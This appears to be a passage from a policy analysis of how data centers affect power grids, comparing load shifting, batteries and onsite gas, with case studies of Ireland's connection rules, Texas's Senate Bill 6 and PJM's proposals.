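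Coal plants are cheap to run but slow to adjust. Without load shifting, the Mid-Atlantic's plants cut output during the day, when solar power is abundant, and raise it in the evening. Flexible data centers use more power when demand is low, so the remaining coal plants can run steadily. Their average output rises from 50% to 59% of capacity, and the added coal outweighs the benefit of using more solar power.

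Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025) checked this explanation by making wind and solar 30% more expensive in their Texas model. The two sources' share of generation fell to 21%, and coal plants stayed open. Under these conditions, load shifting raised emissions by up to 5%, according to an earlier version of their study, *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*.

The 40% reduction in Texas is probably too optimistic for 2030. The model puts no limit on new capacity, uses perfect forecasts of weather and demand, and includes no cost for shifting computing work. Rhodium expects developers to add little extra capacity by 2030, and without new wind farms the result in Texas would be closer to that in the Mid-Atlantic. In most places, load shifting also doesn't cancel out the emissions that data centers add. In the same model, their growth raises emissions by 20% in the Mid-Atlantic, 24% in the western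 states and 58% in Texas.

The largest savings also need much more flexibility than Ember expects. Knittel and colleagues find that a 2% saving in Texas requires at least 21% of the shiftable work to be flexible, or about 4% of all data center demand. Ember's global estimate of flexibility is 3% of capacity, which is just under 4% of demand if data centers run at 80% of capacity. The saving at that level would probably be slightly below 2%. Household bills would fall by less because they also cover local wires and other costs outside the model.

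These results describe data centers that shift work every day to follow prices. Relieving the grid requires shifting work for far fewer hours. A data center that cuts its power by 25% for 100 hours a year postpones 0.3% of its annual electricity use. Even if all of that electricity came from coal instead of gas, the data center's emissions would rise by well under 1%.

### What batteries cost and save

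In *The Storage Solution*, a study from Georgetown and Duke universities, Burnand and Hitchcock (2026) argue that batteries can lower both costs and emissions as data centers grow. They cite a projection that US power-sector emissions in 2030 could be up to 28% higher than without new data centers. Batteries can store surplus renewable power for the evening and provide backup without exhaust. Companies can also install them quickly, which may avoid or postpone spending on power plants and transmission lines.

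These savings depend heavily on how often the battery is used. Suppose a 100-megawatt battery that stores 400 megawatt-hours costs $80 million, and its owner has to recover 10% of that each year. If the battery only covers 100 hours of grid peaks a year, it delivers 10,000 megawatt-hours at a cost of $800 each, not counting the power to charge it. If it discharges fully every day, that cost falls to about $55. Evolved Energy Research also concludes that storage is expensive when it runs only during rare curtailments, but can pay off if peak and off-peak electricity prices differ enough for the owner to use it often.

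A battery's effect on emissions depends on what charges it. If 10% of the energy is lost, a battery charged by a coal plant causes about 1,100 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour delivered, roughly twice as much as running a gas turbine at the peak. A battery charged with wind power that would otherwise go to waste causes almost none. Batteries can therefore keep coal plants running overnight for the same reason that load shifting can.

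In the MIT model, flexible data centers also reduce investment in batteries, because both move demand away from the peak. If a grid adds both, as Ember recommends, the second one added saves less money than it would have alone.

### When households pay twice

Utilities recover most of the fixed cost of power lines and power stations through bills. If a utility builds for a data center that then uses its own gas plant, the country has paid for two sets of equipment. The developer pays for the gas plant, and the utility's other customers may pay for the utility equipment left idle.

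In a simple example, a utility has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and sells 40 terawatt-hours, so it must collect $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours pays $1,000 toward these costs. A one-gigawatt data center applies for a connection. It would buy 7 terawatt-hours a year, and expanding the grid for it would cost $200 million a year. All customers pay the same rate.

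| What happens | Fixed costs | Sales | Household's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $4.0 billion | 40 TWh | $1,000 |
| The utility expands, and the data center buys grid power | $4.2 billion | 47 TWh | $894 |
| The utility expands, but the data center uses its own plant | $4.2 billion | 40 TWh | $1,050 |
| The data center buys grid power but leaves the grid at peaks, so the utility doesn't expand | $4.0 billion | 47 TWh | $851 |

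Onsite power can give households either the lowest or the highest bills. It lowers bills when the data center buys grid power for most of the year and reliably switches off the grid at peak demand, so the utility can avoid expanding. It raises bills when the utility expands anyway. An ordinary connection lowers household bills here only because the expansion costs less than $700 million a year. Above that, bills would rise.

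Research on avoiding new construction supports the favorable case. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), a summary of a Duke University report, finds that even modest cuts in data centers' peak use of grid power could substantially reduce the new generating capacity the United States needs over the next decade. Data centers can make these cuts by adjusting their computing work or using onsite power.

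Large customers seldom pay the same rate as households. Texas, for example, has traditionally divided the cost of its transmission lines according to how much power each customer draws during four summer peaks. A data center that switches to onsite power during those peaks can avoid most of the charge, even though it uses the lines for the rest of the year. The switch may save the state from building new lines, but other customers have to cover the data center's share of the existing ones.

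When a data center runs on its own power plant and keeps a grid connection as backup, the utility reserves capacity for it. If the data center pays only for the energy it takes from the grid, other customers pay for most of that capacity.

A data center with no grid connection can still affect household bills through the price of gas. In *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, Rissman and Gimon (2026) predict that off-grid plants will drive up both gas and electricity rates. Both work with Energy Innovation, a think tank that favors clean energy. Higher demand for gas could plausibly raise both rates, because homes burn gas for heating and the grid's power stations burn it to make electricity. If developers built 115 gigawatts of simple onsite plants and ran them at 60% of full output, the plants would use about a sixth as much gas as the United States uses now.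 Grid-connected data centers would also increase demand for gas, but efficient power stations would burn less of it for the same electricity.

### The options compared

The costs below are per megawatt-hour. Those for peak use come from the worked examples above and assume 100 hours a year.

| Option | Relief at the peak | Cost | Emissions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | None | About $65 to $85 | Depends on the grid, likely to fall over time | Up to 7 years in the US, 10 in some European hubs |
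| Load shifting | About 3% of capacity worldwide, 10% at Ember's Texas campuses | Delayed or lost computing, up to $11,400 for busy inference | Tiny change if rare; daily shifting can lower or raise them | Fast once software and customer agreements are in place |
| Existing backup diesels | Up to the full draw for one to three days | About $300 for fuel | Little carbon dioxide in total, heavy local pollution | Already installed, but permits limit their use |
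| Onsite gas at peaks only | Up to 48% of capacity at Ember's Texas campuses | Up to $5,000, plus fuel | About 1% of those from running all year | Depends on permits and turbine deliveries |
| Onsite gas all year | Keeps the load off the grid, but leaves nothing more to cut | $100 to $165 | Usually 63% to 80% above average grid power | Often years faster than a grid connection |
| Larger battery | Up to the full draw, usually for two to four hours | About $800 at peaks only, $55 if used daily, plus charging | Depends on the power that charges it | Fast to install, but usually needs a grid connection |

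## Why is the effect so large in Ireland?

Ember puts the effect of shifting computing work below 0.6% of peak demand in all but two markets, and Ireland is probably one of the two. This large effect comes from shifting work, not from onsite power, for which Ember's worked case is in Texas. It is large because data centers account for so much of Ireland's peak demand, a share Ember expects to rise from 19% to 24% by 2030, according to EcoPortal. A share that large also makes onsite power more valuable to Ireland.

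### The arithmetic

Once data centers' share of the peak is known, Ember's calculation comes down to one multiplication:

*relief as a share of peak = data centers' share of peak × share of their draw that they can cut*

Uptime Institute's *Ireland* (2026) puts the country's peak demand at 6 gigawatts and its average demand at around 4. If the peak stayed at 6 gigawatts, data centers that accounted for 24% of it would draw 1.44 gigawatts. The table compares these data centers in Ireland with the same data centers in Texas, where Ember's figures imply a peak of about 137.5 gigawatts in 2030. The table assumes, for illustration, that onsite power could replace half of their draw.

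| | Ireland | The same data centers in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 6 GW | 137.5 GW |
| Data centers' draw | 1.44 GW | 1.44 GW |
| Data centers' share of peak | 24% | 1% |
| Relief from shifting 3% of the draw | 43 MW, or 0.7% of peak | 43 MW, or 0.03% of peak |
| Relief from onsite power for half the draw | 720 MW, or 12% of peak | 720 MW, or 0.5% of peak |

The data centers free the same number of megawatts in Ireland and Texas, but Ireland's peak is 23 times smaller. Ember's two Texas campuses could shift 550 megawatts, nearly 13 times as much as the whole Irish fleet in this example, but that would be only 0.4% of the Texas peak.

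The 43 megawatts from load shifting is a small gain for the Irish grid, about the output of one small gas turbine. Onsite power would provide 720 megawatts, comparable to a large power station. Ireland's percentage for load shifting is therefore high mainly because its grid is small, and most of the possible relief would still have to come from generators and batteries.

### How much do Irish data centers draw?

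Ireland's Central Statistics Office published its figures for 2025 on 7 July 2026. Collins (2026), in *Ireland's data center electricity consumption rises 360% in ten years*, reports that data centers used 23% of the country's electricity. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island*, which checked press reports against the official release, concludes that this could be the highest share of any country.

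Data centers' 23% is a share of the year's energy, so their share of peak demand is lower. If average demand is 4 gigawatts, 23% of it is 920 megawatts, or about 15% of a 6-gigawatt peak. *Data centre power demand hits 1,000MW blackout risk safety threshold* (Sargent, 2026) reports a similar figure for their actual draw, a daily peak of 1,000 megawatts in June 2026, which would be 17% of the national peak.

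Ember's starting share of 19% is slightly higher and implies a draw of about 1,140 megawatts. KPMG's *Ireland’s data centre policy reset* reports 1,150 megawatts of data centers in operation in Dublin in the first half of 2025. The close match suggests that Ember may have compared peak demand with the data centers' capacity instead of the power they actually draw. Uptime Institute's estimate of 600 megawatts looks too low, because it would be only 15% of average demand and the same article puts data centers' share of energy above 20%.

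Ember's forecast for 2030 also looks high next to that of EirGrid, the national grid operator. EirGrid has forecast that data centers could account for 30% of electricity demand by 2030, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid*. If average demand remains two-thirds of the peak, 30% of the energy corresponds to 20% of the peak, not 24%. Shifting 3% of the data center load would then cut the peak by exactly 0.6%, and Ireland would barely count as an exception.

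Irish data centers may also be able to shift less of their load than Ember's global average of 3%. That average depends on AI training, and FactCheckNI describes Ireland as a host for the cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. If Irish data centers did half as much training as the global average, they could shift perhaps 1.5% of their load, which would reduce the peak by less than 0.4% even at Ember's 24% share. Onsite power doesn't depend on the kind of computing, so where the equipment exists, its advantage over load shifting is probably larger in Ireland than in Texas.

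### How fast is the load growing?

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, according to IIEA's *Data Centre's in Ireland*. The 360% increase in Collins' headline matches the rise in data centers' share from 5% to 23%. If total electricity use also grew over those ten years, data centers' consumption rose by more than 360%.

Forecasts up to 2035 are fairly similar. Data centers are expected to take at least 30% of the power supply in 2030 and to use more electricity than any other sector by 2035, according to an IEA review reported in The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion must align with energy security and wider social needs* (2025). The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee heard projections in September 2026 that data centers would account for about 35% of demand by 2035.

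Beyond that, the outcome depends on how many new data centers get connections. In a University College Cork presentation at a seminar with the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI, 2026), the share stays at around a quarter with existing connection agreements alone, but reaches 55% by 2040 if the data centers that a new connection policy might add are included.

| Year | Data centers' share of Irish electricity |
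|---|---|
| 2015 | 5% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2025 | 23% |
| 2030, forecast | About 30% |
| 2035, forecast | About 35% |
| 2040, if the new policy brings all the expected growth | 55% |

The Cork presentation also predicts that data centers will drive more peak demand than all other sectors combined by 2035. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's 35%, which would correspond to about 23% of the peak at today's ratio of average to peak demand. The prediction makes more sense if it is based on the full connection capacity of every new data center, including those that would still be adding servers.

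Prospective data centers in Ireland could use more electricity than the whole country does now. The energy regulator has identified projects that could need another 5.8 gigawatts, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). Running at 80% of capacity, they would use about 41 terawatt-hours a year. The whole country now uses about 35 terawatt-hours a year, based on an average demand of 4 gigawatts. The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed entire power usage of Irish Republic* (2026) reports that government-backed policy could allow this growth by 2040.

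### The freeze around Dublin

The Irish dispute goes back to 2021, when a senior EirGrid executive drew attention to data centers' demand for power, according to The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026). Most of the load is in the Dublin region, where developers were building data centers faster than the grid company could add lines and power stations.

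The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator, responded that year with what KPMG calls an effective moratorium on additional connections. Formally, the CRU told the grid companies to judge each application by the data center's location, whether the developer would provide generation that can run on demand, and whether the data center could cut its demand on request. This amounted to a refusal in the Dublin area, where an earlier Ember report, excerpted in REGlobal's *Europe’s AI ambitions at risk of gridlock*, describes a de facto moratorium until 2028.

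The load kept growing despite the restrictions because developers with earlier agreements could finish their buildings and add servers up to their contracted limits. The Irish Times' *Tenth of Irish renewable electricity lost in 2025 due to grid constraints* (2026) reports that demand from large energy users, including data centers, rose by another 9% in 2025. Where data centers have already contracted for far more power than they use, a freeze on new connections can take years to affect peak demand.

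### The connection policy of December 2025

The CRU replaced the restrictions with a connection policy for large energy users on 12 December 2025. The Electricity Association of Ireland, an industry body, describes the policy in a position paper, EAI (2026). Network access used to be the only question, but the new policy also covers whether the system has enough supply and what a new data center would contribute to it.

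EAI lists these requirements for new data centers:

- The developer must provide dispatchable generation or storage, onsite or nearby, at least equal to the data center's maximum import capacity.
- The plant must be able to support the grid, and the CRU expects it to take part in the electricity markets, including the capacity market.
- The data center can increase its demand only as the plant is delivered and performs.

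The policy also covers renewable supply. After a six-year transition, new Irish renewable projects must supply 80% of the data center's annual electricity.

Under the market requirement, EirGrid, rather than the data center, would normally decide whether the plant runs at the peak, because EirGrid tells dispatchable plants in the Irish wholesale market when to run. The capacity market also pays owners to be available when supply is short.

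The Irish case differs from Ember's Texas case, where onsite power replaces grid power behind the meter. Suppose an Irish data center has a 100-megawatt connection, draws 80 megawatts and has a 100-megawatt gas plant that sells to the market. At full output, the plant leaves a net 20 megawatts for other customers. If the data center also pauses a quarter of its computing, that rises to 40 megawatts. Load shifting therefore gives the grid further relief even when the plant could cover the whole load, provided the site's connection lets it export the surplus.

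Storage could provide the required megawatts and still run out. Supplying 80 megawatts through five windless winter days takes 9,600 megawatt-hours, but a 100-megawatt battery with four hours of storage holds only 400. The renewable requirement doesn't prevent this shortfall, because it applies to the whole year, not to each hour.

The policy will probably do little to reduce peak demand in 2030. It applies to new data centers, and the Cork projection is that data centers with existing agreements will account for about 25% of electricity demand by then. Reducing their demand at the peak depends on load shifting and the equipment they already own. Lannoye, of the research institute EPRI, reports that behind-the-meter resources in Ireland already provide demand response and other services to the grid.

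### When data centers leave the grid without warning

Switching to backup power relieves the grid only if the grid operator expects it. A fault on a power line can make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, and data centers' protection systems may respond by moving the servers to batteries and then to diesel generators. If many data centers switch at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, its frequency rises, and power stations may disconnect to avoid damage.

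EirGrid treats 1,000 megawatts of data center demand as the safety threshold, above which such a drop risks a blackout. Sargent reports that demand reached this threshold in June 2026, citing documents released under freedom of information. New rules are coming but will take time to have an effect.

A small grid is vulnerable to a sudden loss of load because its spinning machines store less energy, so its frequency rises faster. In a simplified calculation, the initial rate of rise is the grid's normal frequency times the lost load, divided by twice the stored energy. On a 50-hertz grid with 25,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing 1,000 megawatts of load raises the frequency by 1 hertz per second. With ten times the stored energy, the frequency would rise a tenth as fast. Ireland's small size therefore increases both the value of a planned switch and the danger of an unplanned one.

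A separate claim is that Ireland has too little generation. In Wilson's *Data centres causing Irish grid to go 'into emergency mode'*, the columnist Fintan O'Toole says the grid went into emergency generation mode twice in the summer of 2026. The Irish Examiner reports that EirGrid has warned of a "potentially challenging situation" in meeting demand between 2026 and 2028. This warning makes tight supply plausible, but it does not confirm the two episodes or show that data centers caused them.

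### The dispute over further growth

The energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, says the government is managing data centers' energy use appropriately. He was responding to a UN report that called Ireland a "cautionary tale" (The Irish Times, *Data centres’ energy use being ‘managed appropriately’ by Government, Darragh O’Brien says*, 2026). Supporters of data center growth warn that halting it completely would discourage investment in digital services and AI (The Irish Times, *The data centre dilemma*, 2026).

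Cornwall Insight's *LEAPing into Action* argues that new data centers could absorb renewable power that now goes to waste. Ireland lost a tenth of its renewable electricity in 2025 because of grid constraints. But a data center in Dublin cannot use surplus wind power from the west when the lines carrying it are congested, and one that runs steadily also needs electricity on calm days. The argument is strongest for data centers that are near wind farms and can shift work to windy hours.

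Daly (2024), in a study for Friends of the Earth Ireland, finds that growth in data center demand has matched growth in renewable energy and so slowed the fall in emissions. Dozens of data centers have or want gas connections. Daly argues that their onsite plants are less efficient than the grid's and that official projections undercount the onsite plants.

The Cork presentation models a switch to 80% renewable electricity after six years, and the fossil power used before then adds to this concern. If fossil fuels supplied all electricity until the switch, a data center with constant demand would use as much fossil power in its first six years as in the next 30. If the renewable share instead rose steadily from zero to 80%, it would use as much in its first six years as in the next 18.

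Gas dependence also affects prices. *The Cost of Data Centres* models how constant demand raises wholesale prices on a grid that relies on gas. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price for all electricity sold in the market, so extra demand can raise costs for other customers too. If the increase averaged €5 per megawatt-hour, a household using 4 megawatt-hours a year would pay €20 more.

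Whether data centers cover such costs is disputed. In *Do data centres pay their own way?*, the economist Lynch (2026) has no doubt that they impose massive costs on the power system, but calls the answer to the title's question "not straightforward". Lynch also questions how far the technology industry's wider activity in Ireland depends on data centers there. If companies would keep their Irish offices anyway, the jobs and taxes from those offices should not count as a benefit of the data centers.

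Evidence on that point may emerge soon. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) reports that large computing companies are turning away from Dublin because power and grid access are limited. If they build data centers elsewhere and their Irish offices continue to grow, the link is probably weak.

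## Which rules would make data centers provide relief?

Ember recommends pairing load shifting with clean onsite generation, but concludes that the benefits of onsite power depend on regulation as well as on what developers build. EcoPortal explains that under weak regulation, developers may keep relying on gas and households may bear duplicated costs.

Onsite power and load shifting make up for each other's limits, because the work that can wait soon runs out and every megawatt of onsite power costs money. *Powering AI through grid-positive data centers* (Brijs, Geerinck and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, models a data center that loses half its grid capacity for 10% of the year. If it does nothing to compensate, it fails to complete 3% to 4% of its computing, and each percent lost reduces profit by 1.5% to 2%. Load shifting typically recovers only 20% to 60% of the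 loss. Batteries and especially gas turbines can recover the rest.

A developer with an ordinary grid connection has little reason to do either. Governments and grid operators are trying four kinds of rule to change that:

| Rule | What the data center does | Why it would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Non-firm connection | Draws less power when the grid operator tells it to | It connects years earlier |
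| Bring your own generation | Adds new supply to match its demand | It may not be able to connect otherwise |
| Emergency curtailment | Cuts its draw or starts backup generators when supply runs short | The law requires it |
| Payment for flexibility | Sells cuts to the grid operator | It earns money |

### Non-firm connections

British grid operators have to assume that a large customer will draw full power even on the worst winter evening, according to EPRI. If a line has 60 megawatts to spare on that evening, a 100-megawatt data center has to wait for a bigger line. With a non-firm connection, it could draw 100 megawatts for most of the year and cut back to 60 when the line is full.

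Brijs and colleagues estimate that such a connection can shorten a wait of five to ten years or more to two to four years. Connecting up to three years earlier is worth as much as $8 million per megawatt to the developer. How much computing the data center loses depends on how often the grid operator uses its right to cut power. If half the connection is non-firm and the operator withdraws that half for 30% of the year, a data center without batteries, generators or load shifting could lose 8% of its computing.

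In the most congested parts of northwest Europe, grid operators can typically offer only connections with deep and frequent cuts in power. A data center there needs its own generators, but pollution rules and long delivery times make these hard to install. Many developers wait for a firm connection instead, which current rules usually allow. Brijs and colleagues argue that regulators may have to remove that option where a firm connection would harm the system.

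At least fifteen European Union countries now have some form of flexible connection agreement, according to Agora Energiewende's *Value and enablers of data centre flexibility in Europe* (2026), written with the consultancy Deloitte. The terms differ by country, and not all suit data centers. Agora recommends common templates with clear minimum requirements. It also wants data centers to be allowed to meet their obligation by paying another customer at the same substation to cut its demand. A data center running urgent work could then provide relief without slowing its servers or buying a generator.

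Britain is still deciding what to offer. In February 2026, its energy regulator, Ofgem, set out a reform of grid connections for large customers, after the queue grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts in about seven months. Green Software Foundation's *Data Centers as Flexible Grid Participants* (2026), a response to the reform, notes that only 71 of the roughly 140 data centers in the queue reported a final decision to invest. Those 71 account for about 20 of the data centers' 50 gigawatts in the queue.

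Ofgem is considering whether to make non-firm or ramped connections a condition of joining the grid. A ramped connection starts small and grows in stages, which suits operators that add servers gradually. Many developers told the system operator they would accept staged connections in return for earlier dates. But in March these connections had no standard terms yet, and officials were still writing the technical rules. In September, the law firm BCLP's note *data center complexity goes beyond grid connectivity* advised investors to check when each project will be connected and what rights the grid company has to curtail it. For now, the relief Britain gets from a new data center depends heavily on individual contracts.

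### Bringing your own generation

A non-firm connection helps when power lines are full. If a region has too few power stations, a data center can also help by adding one. Under a bring-your-own-generation rule, the developer must supply new capacity equal to some or all of its demand. The plant may be behind the meter or elsewhere on the grid. Ireland's December 2025 policy is a strict version of this rule.

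PJM, the grid that includes Virginia, is short of generation. Brijs and colleagues report that the price in its capacity market, which customers ultimately pay, rose about tenfold in two years, and that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the 2025–26 increase to data centers.

In 2025 PJM suggested treating some new data centers as "non-capacity-backed load". PJM would not buy capacity for them, and they would be the first to lose grid power in a shortage. If PJM were 400 megawatts short, a 1,000-megawatt data center of this kind would have to cut its draw by 400 megawatts before PJM cut off anyone else. Teneo's *How Data Centers are Remaking the U.S Electricity Sector* (2025) describes resistance to the idea, and PJM gave up on making it compulsory.

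In January 2026, PJM's board returned to a similar bargain, deciding that new large customers should either bring new generation or accept curtailment before other customers. A month earlier, federal regulators had ordered PJM to offer non-firm service to data centers that share a site with a power plant.

The market monitor wanted a stricter rule. It argued in a complaint to the federal regulator that PJM may connect new data centers only when it has enough capacity to serve them, according to *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly 300% through 2035*. This would protect existing customers without relying on any data center to cut its draw from the grid, but it would turn away data centers that could run safely for all but a few hours a year.

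### Emergency curtailment in Texas

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, covers customers that draw at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has to order blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can require large customers whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand to run those generators or draw less power from the grid. The law also created a voluntary program that pays large customers to cut demand before an expected emergency.

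The compulsory cuts make blackouts in homes and hospitals less likely. Because ERCOT calls for them when other resources are running out, they reduce the number of power stations Texas needs only if planners count on them in advance. With a non-firm connection, planners can leave the data center's full draw out of peak demand from the start.

Senate Bill 6 also requires state approval before a data center shares a site with an existing power plant. The approval for the gas plant in Freestone County set a 30-minute deadline for returning power to the grid. A July 2026 order has similar terms for a data center beside a wind farm. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that the data center must cut its demand rapidly in emergencies, and that the order limits its participation in programs that pay customers for such cuts. Without that limit, other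 customers could pay the data center for cuts it already has to make.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid and ordered an audit of every request. Developers that failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

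Within a week, several operators had accepted the governor's standards, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara. Power companies endorsed ERCOT's plan to study connection requests in batches instead of one at a time (Patel 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Batch studies should be more realistic, because each new data center changes how much grid capacity is available to the others.

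The rules may change again if governor-elect Gina Hinojosa goes ahead with a pause on permits, but by then the state would already have approved the roughly 26 gigawatts of onsite gas plants that Thomas counts.

### Paying for flexibility

Markets already pay some customers to use less power at the peak, but these payments are usually too small to influence data centers. Brijs and colleagues conclude that lower energy and grid costs alone typically do not persuade a data center to change where it connects or how it runs. This is partly because, by their estimates, an earlier connection is worth up to $8 billion per gigawatt to the developer, while the power stations and lines that a flexible data center makes unnecessary are worth only $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Even if the grid company paid the developer that entire saving, it would be far less than the developer gains from connecting earlier.

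The Green Software Foundation says managers also have a personal reason to avoid cutting power use. A successful cut earns the company a little money, but a manager whose cut disrupts a customer's service may lose their job.

Payment works better for batteries, since customers do not notice when a data center uses them. In Dublin, Microsoft and the equipment maker Eaton tested UPS batteries that help stabilize the grid's frequency without changing the computing work. In another project, a 70-megawatt data center could draw on 35 megawatts of batteries in under five seconds.

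Operators can also offer discounts to customers who accept delays. Google sells a "Flex" version of its Gemini service for about half the standard price, and in return it can delay or interrupt the work. Brijs and colleagues find that such discounts have so far depended on the supply of computing power, not the state of the grid. If providers linked them to grid conditions, they could shift some of the inference that Ember treats as immovable.

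For the largest companies, the most valuable reward for flexibility is a grid connection. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, finds that American utilities and data centers both want this trade but are still looking for common operating guidelines. Utilities need to know how many megawatts they can count on data centers to cut and for how long, and data centers need to know how often they will have to make those cuts.

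### BloombergNEF's comparison of connection policies

BloombergNEF's November 2026 study, *Powering the Data Center Boom*, reviews policies for connecting data centers in 17 markets. It scores them on simplicity, the burden on developers, evidence that they speed up connections, and whether they lead to cleaner power. The main finding is that most of the policies are too new to judge, because few data centers have gone through the new processes from application to connection.

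| Policy | How it works | BloombergNEF's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity requirements | Applicants must meet basic criteria before they can join the queue | Simple and light, but with little evidence of faster connections |
| Financial commitments | Applicants pay fees or deposits, or agree to minimum bills | Stronger evidence of success |
| Competitive processes | Officials rank applicants where capacity is scarce | Priorities differ widely between countries |
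| Batch studies | The grid operator studies many requests together | No evidence yet of a benefit from the first Texas batch |
| Bring your own generation | Developers add supply to offset their demand | Can speed up access, but may favor gas |
| Flexibility requirements | Data centers accept non-firm connections | Can enable faster connections |
| Special economic zones | Governments speed up permits near spare grid capacity | Can shorten permitting |

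Requiring financial commitments has had the clearest result. After Ohio Power introduced a special tariff for large customers, its list of proposed projects shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers often apply in several places when they intend to build only one data center, and a deposit makes the extra applications expensive.

Countries that make data centers compete for scarce capacity use different criteria to choose among them. Singapore favors projects that serve national strategic goals, Spain ranks them by sustainability, and German grid operators give more weight to readiness. None of the three uses price as a criterion, although the French power company EDF does when it offers sites by tender.

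A shorter queue helps planners, but it does not relieve the grid during a peak. The 13 gigawatts of data centers left in Ohio's queue could still draw full power on the coldest evening. Of the seven policies, only bring-your-own-generation and flexibility requirements directly affect how much power a data center takes from the grid or adds to it during those hours. Governments could sensibly combine them with deposits, which remove speculative projects before the grid company negotiates with the serious ones.

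### Two hopeful studies of rare curtailment

Agora Energiewende and researchers at Duke University both conclude that cutting the power data centers draw from the grid for a few hours a year would bring large benefits. Their results look very different from Ember's, mainly because they ask a different question.

Under Agora's rule, data centers get flexible connections in return for drawing less power in 1.5% of the hours of the year. The cuts affect 0.6% of their electricity, about 1 terawatt-hour, and save €500 million a year.

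If data centers use power steadily, removing 0.6% of their annual electricity use in 1.5% of the hours means cutting their draw by an average of 40% in those hours (0.6 ÷ 1.5). That 0.6% is one terawatt-hour, so their annual use is about 167 terawatt-hours and their average draw is 19 gigawatts. A 40% cut would be 7.6 gigawatts. At Ember's rate of 3%, shifting computing work would provide 0.6 gigawatts, less than a tenth of that cut.

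Agora expects only part of the cut to come from shifting computing work. Its press release describes data centers meeting the rule through "workload-shifting and backup generation such as batteries". The model's result is therefore compatible with Ember's low estimate for load shifting, as long as most of the relief comes from onsite power.

Agora's second scenario is harder to reconcile with Ember's estimate. It assumes that data centers continually adjust about 20% of their annual load to suit the power system without disrupting their normal work. This would replace 20 terawatt-hours of thermal generation with renewables, cut carbon dioxide emissions by 5 million tons a year and bring economic gains of up to €1.7 billion a year. If most of that flexibility comes from shifting computing work, Agora is much more optimistic than Ember about how much work can be delayed or moved.

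In the first scenario, managing 1 terawatt-hour avoids €500 million in costs, which also limits what society should pay for relief to €500 per megawatt-hour. A battery that covers only 100 hours of grid peaks costs about $800 per megawatt-hour, and idling busy inference chips costs up to $11,400. On these numbers, the rule pays off if data centers use existing backup, delay work that nobody is waiting for, or install batteries that also earn money on ordinary days. Developers may still choose a more expensive method to connect early.

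In the Duke study, *Rethinking Load Growth*, Tyler Norris and colleagues added a constant new load to past hourly demand on 22 American grids. They assumed that whenever the total passed the grid's previous seasonal peak, the new load would cut its draw by the excess. Cummins' *Addressing Constrained Grids with Onsite Generation* (2025) reproduces the study's illustration for PJM, which shows the cuts as small tips above the old peak. Cummins makes generators, so it has an interest in the result.

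The earlier example of a grid that peaks at 40 gigawatts shows why the cuts add up to so little energy. If other customers' demand averages 39.5 gigawatts during the 100 hours when it is above 39, a new one-gigawatt data center would need to cut its draw by an average of half a gigawatt over those hours. That adds up to 50 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.6% of its annual use. But in the hour when other customers need the full 40 gigawatts, the data center has to draw nothing.

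| Share of the new load's annual energy cut | New load the 22 grids could take |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

Colangelo and colleagues quote a cut of 25% for 200 hours from this research, which is close to the average cut needed for 98 gigawatts. Some hours require a much deeper cut, and a data center that could never cut more than 25% would leave the grid short in those hours, which matter most.

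Norris and colleagues' estimate is also an upper limit because they did not model congestion on the lines within each grid. The study shows that the country's power stations have spare capacity for most of the year, but it does not show that a data center at any particular site could use it.

| Study | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ember | Some AI training can wait, and some sites can switch to their own supply | Shifting can free 3% of capacity worldwide; onsite power can free up to 48% at two Texas campuses |
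| Agora Energiewende | Data centers cut their draw by an average of about 40% in 1.5% of hours, by any means | Europe needs 4 GW less power plant capacity |
| Duke University | New load never pushes total demand above the old peak | US grids have room for 76 to 126 GW |

Agora and Duke estimate the benefit of a cut if it happens, while Ember estimates how large a cut each method can deliver. Together, these estimates make onsite power look more important than either set does alone, because the deepest cuts are far larger than load shifting can provide.

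One critic had dismissed flexible data centers as "a regulatory fiction", so a later Princeton University study modeled data centers that replace grid power with their own supply without interrupting any computing, as Saul (2025) reports in *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. Google funded the research.

Duke's Nicholas Institute (2026) followed up by modeling what utilities would build. In its scenarios, flexible data centers reduce investment in new combined-cycle gas plants by 10% to 50%, and electricity prices fall for both data centers and households. The 10% reduction applies when data centers avoid only the busiest 1% of hours. Moving data centers to regions with cheap renewable power reduces gas investment more than shifting their work to other times.

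### Would data centers keep their promises?

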